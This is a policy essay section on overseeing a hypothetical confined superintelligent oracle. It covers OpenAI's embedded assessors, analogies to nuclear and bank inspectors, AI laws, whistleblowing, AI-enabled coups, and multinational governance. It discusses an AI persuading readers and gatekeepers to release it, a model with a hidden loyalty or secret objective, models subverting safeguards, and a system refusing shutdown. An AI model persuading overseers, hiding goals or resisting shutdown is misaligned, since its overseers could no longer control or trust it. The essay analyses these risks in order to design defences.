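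Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing comes too late to catch dangers that arise in training or internal use, and that it leaves out the company's own procedures. The invented facility never intends to release its oracle, so a test timed to a release would never take place.

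### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside testers have long worked on terms the companies set. When METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's write-up before publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies' most capable internal models, but each company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI gave METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, six days of access to investigate.

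In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company:

| Assessor | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
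| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests missed | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | Six weeks from early December, one public report |
| Goodfire | Analyse the models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |

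**Access.** Depending on the task, outside assessors at OpenAI can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff will study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

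**Disputes.** A disagreement goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, and then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which has the power to halt a release.

**Talking to staff.** NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet people who are not on the approved list. But OpenAI would still know about a worried employee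 before that person could tell the assessors anything useful.

**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI's rules for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and the company screens Transluce's staff for conflicts before they start. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing power and desks. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments but has accepted free access and computing credit from companies, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An assessor that depends on such access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Cooling-off periods, which make individuals wait before they change jobs, do little to address an offer for the whole organisation.

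**Publication.** OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but it cannot ask this of Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. In the principles it set out in September, OpenAI also asks assessors to allow time for problems to be fixed before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, but the board committee will get Transluce's complete findings.

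The published terms don't let assessors pause a training run or block a release. Assessors have to persuade the committee or embarrass the company, and they need findings broad enough to do either. In early December Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). One claim Apollo wants to test is that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use, which nobody could establish from part of one training run.

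Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential condition. This lets readers tell a clean result from an incomplete search.

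### Inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

Other industries have had outside inspectors on site for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two to a site. The owner must give them free office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, which is what Altman promised. Inspectors can talk to workers in private, and nobody at the plant may warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

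Federal examiners work with the largest American banks all year, often in the banks' offices. They can demand any record and question staff under oath.

| | OpenAI's embedded assessors | Nuclear resident inspectors | Examiners at the largest US banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for entry | An agreement with the company | Federal law | Federal law |
| Who chooses them | Their own organisation, with OpenAI's approval in Transluce's case | The regulator | The regulator |
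| Access to staff | Limited, and for Apollo mainly people OpenAI has approved | Any worker, in private | Any employee |
| Length of stay | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Traditionally at most seven years at one site | About five years for the lead examiners of large national banks |
| Power to stop | None | The regulator can close the plant | The regulator can order the bank to end an unsafe practice |

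The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a nuclear plant immediately, although a single inspector cannot. In March 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

Twenty years later, a security guard at the same plant found that colleagues were taking regular naps. The guard told supervisors, who advised being a team player, and then told the NRC. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant throughout, but it asked the plant's owner to investigate itself and dropped the matter when the owner found no evidence. The guard filmed the sleepers, and a television station broadcast the film.

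The facility should let inspectors choose where they look. If they could visit only the machine room, they would miss meetings between readers and gatekeepers in the car park. Inspectors' location mattered at JPMorgan Chase, which lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its chief investment office. More than 100 federal examiners were working at the bank, but none of them were in that office.

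### How inspectors come to serve the inspected

Regulatory capture is the economists' term for a regulator coming to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Inspectors share a building with people they like, depend on for explanations, and may hope to work for one day, so bribery is rarely necessary. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks. One person his team interviewed reported seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job.

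Capture can affect the top of an agency as well as its inspectors. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that its owner could look for cracks. They then let the plant run until mid-February. When workers examined the reactor's lid, they found that acid had eaten through the thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The agency's inspector general concluded that the staff had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost of closing early.

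Such cases show that capture happens, but comparisons are needed to show how much difference the rules make. Many American banks with state charters alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that federal examiners downgraded these banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because both sets of examiners judged the same banks, most of the difference must have come from the examiners. Federal examiners may have been too harsh, but the lenient states also had more bank failures.

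The best experiment on who should pay inspectors took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Ordinary auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The researchers changed several rules together, so it is unclear how much payment alone contributed.

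The evidence that supervisors are lenient towards possible future employers is less clear. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. But David Lucca and colleagues found in 2014 that more examiners left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, which is hard to explain if banks were rewarding leniency. Banks may instead want people who know the rules well.

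Even so, the facility should adopt the waiting period, because it has few drawbacks and former inspectors of a superintelligence would be unusually valuable to its owner. A public body should choose the inspectors and pay them from a fee that the facility cannot withhold. Neither the inspectors nor their close relatives should own shares in the project. If a project lasts longer than six months, the inspectors should rotate one at a time, as the supervisors would, perhaps after a year each.

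### The law in force

Only a government can give outsiders a right of entry that the owner cannot cancel. As of December 2026, neither American state law nor EU law provides for resident inspectors at AI companies.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. These companies also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of how they assess such risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

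The law covers models that nobody releases, but it has gaps that matter for confinement. The invented facility sells nothing, so unless its owner had other large businesses, it would fall below the revenue threshold and escape the duties on internal use. The definition of an incident is also narrow, covering a loss of control that injures someone and a model that deceives its developer to defeat its controls. An oracle that won over the gatekeepers with true statements, and had not yet hurt anyone, might fit neither description.

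The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, but the act gives no official the power to enter a building or halt a system. Each company also writes the framework that it must follow, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. Much of Sawaf's objection therefore still applies. California's attorney general can still investigate, and Nolan reports that the attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in autumn 2026 as part of a wider inquiry into AI-related cybersecurity risks.

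New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version closely follows California's law and uses a similar revenue threshold, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Legislators originally voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban, so New York officials will not be able to order a halt under the act either.

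The European Union regulates the most capable models through its AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit both the EU code and California's law. Companies that sign the code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They must report the most serious disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days, and serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days.

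Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and order a company to withdraw it from the market. But the AI Act's duties mostly depend on a company placing its model on the EU market. A company that kept an oracle for purely internal research could largely avoid them, and withdrawing a model from sale doesn't shut it down. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

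### Proposals in the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would go further, as the news site Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would give officials strong power over products, but no fixed point at which to examine an oracle that is never released. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to nuclear inspection because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended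 actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, three times as long as the facility's whole project.

| Measure | Status | Reaches a model that is never released? | Who may enter? | Who may order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, mainly at companies with large revenue | Nobody under the act | Nobody under the act |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Yes, at companies with large revenue | Nobody under the act | Nobody under the act |
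| EU AI Act and code | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Mostly only if it is on its way to market | No resident inspectors, but the Commission can demand access to the model | The Commission can order it off the market |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Uncertain, without binding standards | No resident evaluators | The new regulator could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Its approval rule applies at release | No resident evaluators | The new regulator, by refusing approval |
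| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, if evaluators see internal models | Government evaluators | The new regulator could block a dangerous model |

Under current law, the facility would be inspected only if its owner agreed. The owner could sign a contract that lets a public body enter at any time and order a halt, and could deposit a large sum with a third party, who would pay it out if the owner broke the contract. This is weaker than a law because a rich enough owner could break the contract and accept the loss.

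### Whistleblowers

Staff see what happens every day, so they can notice problems that inspectors don't think to look for. Any of the facility's 20 staff could report a gatekeeper who approved answers without reading them, or a supervisor who ignored it. Whistleblowing is one of the few checks that works up the hierarchy as well as down, since a junior operator can report the director.

Outside supervision protects the public only if somebody follows up on the problems supervisors find. In 2010 federal examiners at Wells Fargo knew of about 700 whistleblower cases involving employees who gamed the bank's sales targets. An official review in 2017 found no sign that the examiners had investigated the cause. By then the bank had admitted that its staff might have opened about two million accounts without customers' permission.

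Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, says that California generally protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if no law has been broken, but only if their job is to deal with such risks. At the facility, it would probably cover gatekeepers and supervisors, but an engineer who noticed a strange cable might have to rely on the state's general law.

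European law is broader. It protects people who report breaches of the AI Act to the authorities, and in some cases people who go public, for example when the authorities fail to act or the public faces imminent danger. New York's act has no whistleblower protections of its own, so employees there depend on the state's labour law.

The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed safety researchers shows how unclear the limits on what employees may share with outside assessors can be. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for speaking out. Whoever is right, employees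 who meet assessors need written rules on what they may share, because without them cautious employees will share nothing.

Confinement worsens the conflict between secrecy and reporting to outsiders. Someone who reads the oracle's output might report in good faith that the facility is suppressing a cure, and attach the oracle's argument for its own release. The oracle's words would then reach outsiders through the channel meant to protect them. Refusing such reports wouldn't solve the problem, because the accusation might be true.

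Since 1998, employees of American intelligence agencies have been able to take an urgent concern involving classified information to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The committees found out because the inspector general told them in a letter that the complaint existed. So whoever receives complaints from the facility needs a way to alert overseers further from it without revealing the secret itself.

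A workable rule would let staff report what people did but leave out anything the oracle wrote. An inspector can check a claim like "The director received a private copy of answer 83" against the log. If the complaint is about the content of an answer, the recipient could send the answer's number to an expert who has no other role in the project. The rule cannot guarantee anonymity, because only three people read the raw output and the director could easily guess which of them had complained about it. They therefore need a ban on retaliation that an outside body enforces, and pay that continues if they leave.

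### Another person to persuade

Every outsider who enters is also another person the oracle could persuade or a rival could recruit. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping, and governments have had a reason to distrust inspectors ever since. An outsider may also be harder to vet than an employee, and will return to an organisation with weaker security.

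The size of the first danger depends mainly on what the outsiders read. Suppose the oracle has a 5 per cent chance of winning over each person who reads its raw output. With three readers, it has about a 14 per cent chance of winning over at least one. If two inspectors also read everything, the chance rises to about 23 per cent. If the inspectors read only the logs, it stays at 14 per cent, ignoring any influence the oracle might have on them through the readers.

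Inspectors can do most of their work without reading the oracle's answers. They can check who voted, try the locks, watch an engineer change a part and ask an operator whether anyone has pressed for a quick approval. But to check that the readers edited the answers faithfully, somebody has to compare the edited versions with the originals. Suppose the readers had edited 10 of the 200 answers unfaithfully. A random sample of 10 answers, or about 5,000 words, would have a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of those. A sample of 40 would have a 90 per cent chance, but somebody would have to read 20,000 of the oracle's words. The facility could divide the 40 answers among four people from outside, who would each report only whether the versions matched and then have nothing more to do with the project.

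The risk an inspector poses depends as much on their powers as on what they read. An inspector who can order a halt but cannot approve an answer or widen access is of little use to an oracle trying to escape. The oracle might still persuade the inspector to overlook something, but the facility would then be roughly as safe as it would have been without an inspector. A recruited inspector could do more damage by stealing secrets, so inspectors should follow the same rules on escorts and devices as the engineers, except that the escort should stand out of earshot when inspectors talk to staff.

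Despite these risks, outside inspectors may catch breaches that insiders collectively miss. Suppose the supervisors would overlook a serious breach 20 per cent of the time because they want the project to succeed. An inspector who found only half of those breaches would cut the figure to 10 per cent. An inspector who saw only what the supervisors chose to show would leave it at 20 per cent and falsely reassure the public. Two inspectors with a legal right to go anywhere in the facility are therefore worth the extra risk, but a large team that sees only what it is shown is not.

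## Preventing those in control from using the system for themselves

Inspectors can check whether a facility follows its rules, but the owner may have written those rules to suit themselves. An obedient oracle would help its owner ruin a competitor or win an election, even if it never tried to escape or persuade anyone. People outside the facility would have nothing comparable to defend themselves with.

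### How a few people could seize power

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a handful of people take control of a country. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this protection.

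Suppose everyone who learns of a plot has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance of the plot staying secret is about 0.5 per cent if it needs 50 people and 59 per cent if it needs 5. Both figures may be too low, because real plotters choose accomplices who are likely to agree, but needing fewer people still helps them a great deal.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey that person instead of the law. A developer could train a system to secretly serve one person while an army or a tax office uses it in good faith. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI, which would put them far ahead of everyone else in planning, hacking and weapons design.

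Exclusive access is the main danger at the hypothetical facility, because confinement creates it. When a company releases a model, regulators, journalists and competitors can use it too, but only the people who control the questions can use a confined oracle. Confinement therefore makes escape less likely but increases what those people can gain by abusing the system.

An oracle that only answers questions can't replace soldiers, but it could have a hidden loyalty and give slanted advice. For example, it might recommend a way of making the vaccine that depends on an ingredient only its owner sells. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could detect something similar by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk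 to the model failed. Auditors at the facility would therefore need to see how the oracle was trained, and even then a superintelligence might hide a loyalty better than that model did.

There are good objections to the argument about coups. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the evidence comes from older coups and guesses about future AI. Exclusive access may not last long if competitors are only months behind. A coup also needs people to occupy the ministries and arrest the opposition, which an oracle cannot do. But the political scientist Naunihal Singh concluded from a study of coups in Ghana that soldiers mostly side with whoever they expect to win, which is why plotters hurry to seize the radio station. If he is right, an oracle could greatly help a coup by telling a few officers what to broadcast, even if it commanded no troops.

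Developers can train an AI to refuse unlawful requests from its keepers, but whoever controls the training can also remove the refusal. A system that judges whether their orders are legitimate will also sometimes be wrong, and might refuse an order to shut down.

A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that anyone who attempts such a coup also makes it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power. The plotters have to trust the AI with the coup and can't easily use other people to control it. Similarly, a director who wanted private conversations with the oracle would have to remove the readers and gatekeepers, who also protect the director from the oracle. Even a selfish director therefore has some reason to keep them.

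### A charter and a panel to apply it

The facility should have a short public charter listing the purposes for which the oracle may be used. This is safer than listing forbidden purposes, because nobody can foresee every abuse. The vaccine question would come under the prevention and treatment of disease. Some subjects should be off limits whatever the purpose, including living individuals and any body that oversees the facility. The director should not be able to amend the charter, and amendments should take effect only after the current 200 questions are finished, so that an owner cannot claim an urgent exception halfway through.

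A charter has little effect unless somebody applies it to each question. The facility could give this job to a purpose panel of three outsiders. Whoever proposes a question would tell the panel who wants the answer, what they plan to do with it and who stands to gain. Panel members could not be among those who stand to gain, or work for them, and any one member could keep a question off the list. The panel would decide before the oracle answered, so its members could not be misled by the answer, as the gatekeepers could.

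A clever director would split an improper question into several that look innocent, such as one about how public agencies weigh evidence and another about which arguments persuade judges to delay an order. The panel should therefore judge the list of questions as a whole as well as each question on it.

The panel's decisions and the supervisors' version of the log should go to a body outside the director's chain of command. If the state owns the facility, that body should include people who would lose if the government gained too much power. For much the same reason, an opposition member chairs the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending.

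Sharing the results removes much of the incentive for abuse. If the facility publishes each answer to everyone at once, its owner can't use the answer before anyone else does. When an answer is too dangerous to publish, the facility could give it to several bodies with different interests, such as the health ministries of different countries. This increases the risk of a leak, and for some answers the risk will be too great. If an answer is too dangerous for any of those ministries to have, the owner should not have it either.

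### A director who wants to defeat a regulator

Suppose that three months into the project, the public body that appoints the inspectors proposes to close the facility. The director thinks this is a mistake that will lead to deaths, and may be right. The director tells one of the questioners to ask the oracle how the facility can get the closure order withdrawn.

The answer might contain a sound legal argument, but it might also explain what each of the regulator's members fears and how to exploit that fear. The director would then have both, even if they wanted only the legal argument.

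| Who | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner | The director's request | Refuse to pass it on, since it is not on the agreed list |
| Purpose panel (3) | The request, its stated purpose and who would gain | Refuse it; one member is enough |
| Readers (3) | The raw answer, if the question gets that far | Cut whatever the question did not ask for, and warn the gatekeepers |
| Gatekeepers (5) | The question and the edited answer | Hold the answer back; one objection is enough |
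| Supervisors (3) | Who asked, who edited and who approved | Block the release |
| Inspectors and the outside body | The log and the panel's decisions | Order a halt and investigate the director |

The panel should refuse the request because it concerns a body that oversees the facility. The director can still hire lawyers and go to court, where the regulator will have lawyers too. If the two sides really disagree about evidence, such as whether a step in the vaccine process is safe, the director could propose that question instead. The facility would then send the answer to the regulator and the director at the same time.

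A dishonest director would disguise the question. Suppose the purpose panel sees through the disguise half the time, and each gatekeeper has an independent 30 per cent chance of recognising what the answer is for and objecting. Any objection would go to the panel, which would now know what to look for. The director would get the answer about 8 per cent of the time.

That assumes the gatekeepers are not afraid of the director, who hires and pays them. If fear cut each gatekeeper's chance of objecting to 5 per cent, the director would get the answer about 39 per cent of the time. The director should therefore have to get the outside body's consent before dismissing a gatekeeper or changing their pay while the project is running.

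### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A charter can restrain the director only as long as the facility's owner accepts it, and a more powerful body may want to set it aside. In 2026, for example, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its model Claude.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use it for some intelligence work and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

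In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

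The Pentagon feared depending on a supplier that could interfere. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor the military depends on creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

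The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic could do what Michael feared. Once the company had delivered a model, it could not change it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asked it. The two limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct way of knowing whether the Pentagon kept to them. Its usage policy was like a charter with no panel to approve questions and no records for outsiders to read.

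Anthropic did have influence, because it shaped each new version's behaviour through training. The D.C. Circuit appeals court relied on this in September, reasoning that the Pentagon would need new versions and could not use systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). This dependence raises a milder form of the worry about hidden loyalties, because anyone who relies on a model has to trust whoever trains the next one. The Pentagon tests new models before using them, but it can only test them from outside, like the team that failed in Marks's experiment.

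Anthropic feared a government that would accept no limit except the law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. A government can also change many of the laws that bind it, or secretly interpret them in its own favor. Hegseth's two threats showed how much pressure a government can put on a company that refuses its demands.

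The courts have reached different results because the Pentagon relied on two laws. On 27 August 2026 the California court set aside the designation made under the narrower law and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation made under a broader 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority thought a supplier could be a risk even if its motives were noble. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

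On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Unless it agrees, the Pentagon can go on excluding Claude under the 2018 law.

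Both fears are reasonable. An unelected company should not decide how a country defends itself, and a government should not be able to remove every limit on a superintelligence by threatening the firm that built it. The two sides argued over who should have the final say, and neither seems to have proposed letting an independent body interpret the limits and check that the Pentagon followed them.

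### Control by a company, a state or several countries

Who owns a facility largely determines who appoints its gatekeepers and who can dismiss them.

| | Company | National government | Several countries jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the gatekeepers | Management | A minister or agency head | A joint board |
| Who can remove them | Management, and the board through it | The executive, within limits that courts may enforce too late | The joint board, by whatever majority its treaty requires |
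| Who decides in an emergency | The chief executive, unless the state takes over | The head of government, often alone | Whoever the treaty names; otherwise the country where the machines are |
| Main danger | Private profit and weak resistance to the state | Abuse by the people who command the army and police | Deadlock, leaks, or one member taking over |

A company is the easiest of the three to restrain, since the state can search its offices and arrest its managers. The same power makes it easier for the state to take over the system in an emergency. If the government decides that an oracle is essential to winning a war, the company's gatekeepers are unlikely to stay in charge for long.

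A democratic government has a better claim to decide what a superintelligence is for. It also has soldiers and prisons, so it would be much harder to stop if it abused the oracle. Legal protection for the people who supervise its use of the oracle may come too late to help. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct in federal agencies. Eight months later a judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

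Emergencies weaken the checks on a government further. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, because the two-person rule binds only the people who carry out the order. In Richard Nixon's last days as president, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House, but he had no clear legal authority to do this.

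Courts also hesitate to intervene in wartime. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". A government that wanted to misuse a confined oracle would therefore have good reason to claim an emergency.

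If several countries share control, each has a reason to stop the others from misusing the system. But agreements to share control can fail. In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed that neither would use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945. A year later Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, and in 1948 Britain gave up its veto. Britain could do little because the United States had the factories and the bombs.

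### Designs for a joint project

The simplest proposal is a single joint laboratory. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else in their territory. This would largely end competition among them. But it would give one laboratory exclusive access on a far larger scale than any company has, so much would depend on who ran it.

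Some proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, which decides most matters by simple majority. CERN's founding convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. These are strong safeguards against abuse, but a laboratory that might discover how to make a new weapon could not publish everything.

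Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes modelling AGI governance on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. It argues that a commercial venture is a better model than CERN or the wartime Manhattan Project because AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment. Under its first agreement, in 1964, the American company Comsat held 61 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. Later rules limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes.

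Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a detailed but tentative plan. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI, and members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that followed the rules would share 10 per cent, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

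| Arrangement | Votes | What a decision needs | Could the largest member decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | One for each member state | Usually a simple majority | No |
| Intelsat in 1964 | By investment, with 61% for the United States | For important decisions, 12.5 points more than the largest member's share | Not on important decisions, but it could block them |
| Forethought's plan | By equity, with 52% for the United States | A simple majority, or two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders for major decisions | Yes on ordinary decisions; it could also block major ones |
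| UN Security Council | One for each of 15 members | For substantive decisions, nine votes and no veto from a permanent member | No, but any of the five permanent members could block them |

Major decisions in Forethought's plan include releasing the model's weights, deploying a model and setting limits on the AI's goals. One of these limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, which addresses the worry about hidden loyalties.

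The plan's draft treaty leaves out the requirement to win over two-thirds of the founders, which is more important than it looks. Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points that carried votes, or 67.5 per cent. If the treaty counted only those votes, the United States could pass even major decisions alone.

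Forethought proposes safeguards in addition to votes to stop the United States from taking over. Half of the computing power would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Britain had no such safeguards in 1946. The weights would be least protected while the model was running, because the computers need them in usable form and whoever controlled the building might copy them.

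**Secrecy.** A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading beyond a multilateral project, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. The Manhattan Project partly supports this view. The Americans relied on Britain to vet Klaus Fuchs, who joined the project with the British mission and passed designs for the bomb to the Soviet Union. But Theodore Hall, an American physicist at the same laboratory, also spied for the Soviet Union.

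Forethought accepts that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one and might fall behind competitors. CERN took about five years to go from a first proposal to a working treaty. Intelsat had a satellite in orbit within eight months of its first agreement, but only because Comsat had already ordered it. A small group of founders could probably agree faster than the whole United Nations, but this would leave most of the world's people without a vote.

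**Vetoes.** Forethought also warns that a project led by the United Nations could get stuck in the Security Council. Deadlock matters little if it only stops an answer from being released, but it is dangerous if it stops members from removing a corrupt gatekeeper or inspecting a suspicious file. Those powers should therefore not require everyone's agreement.

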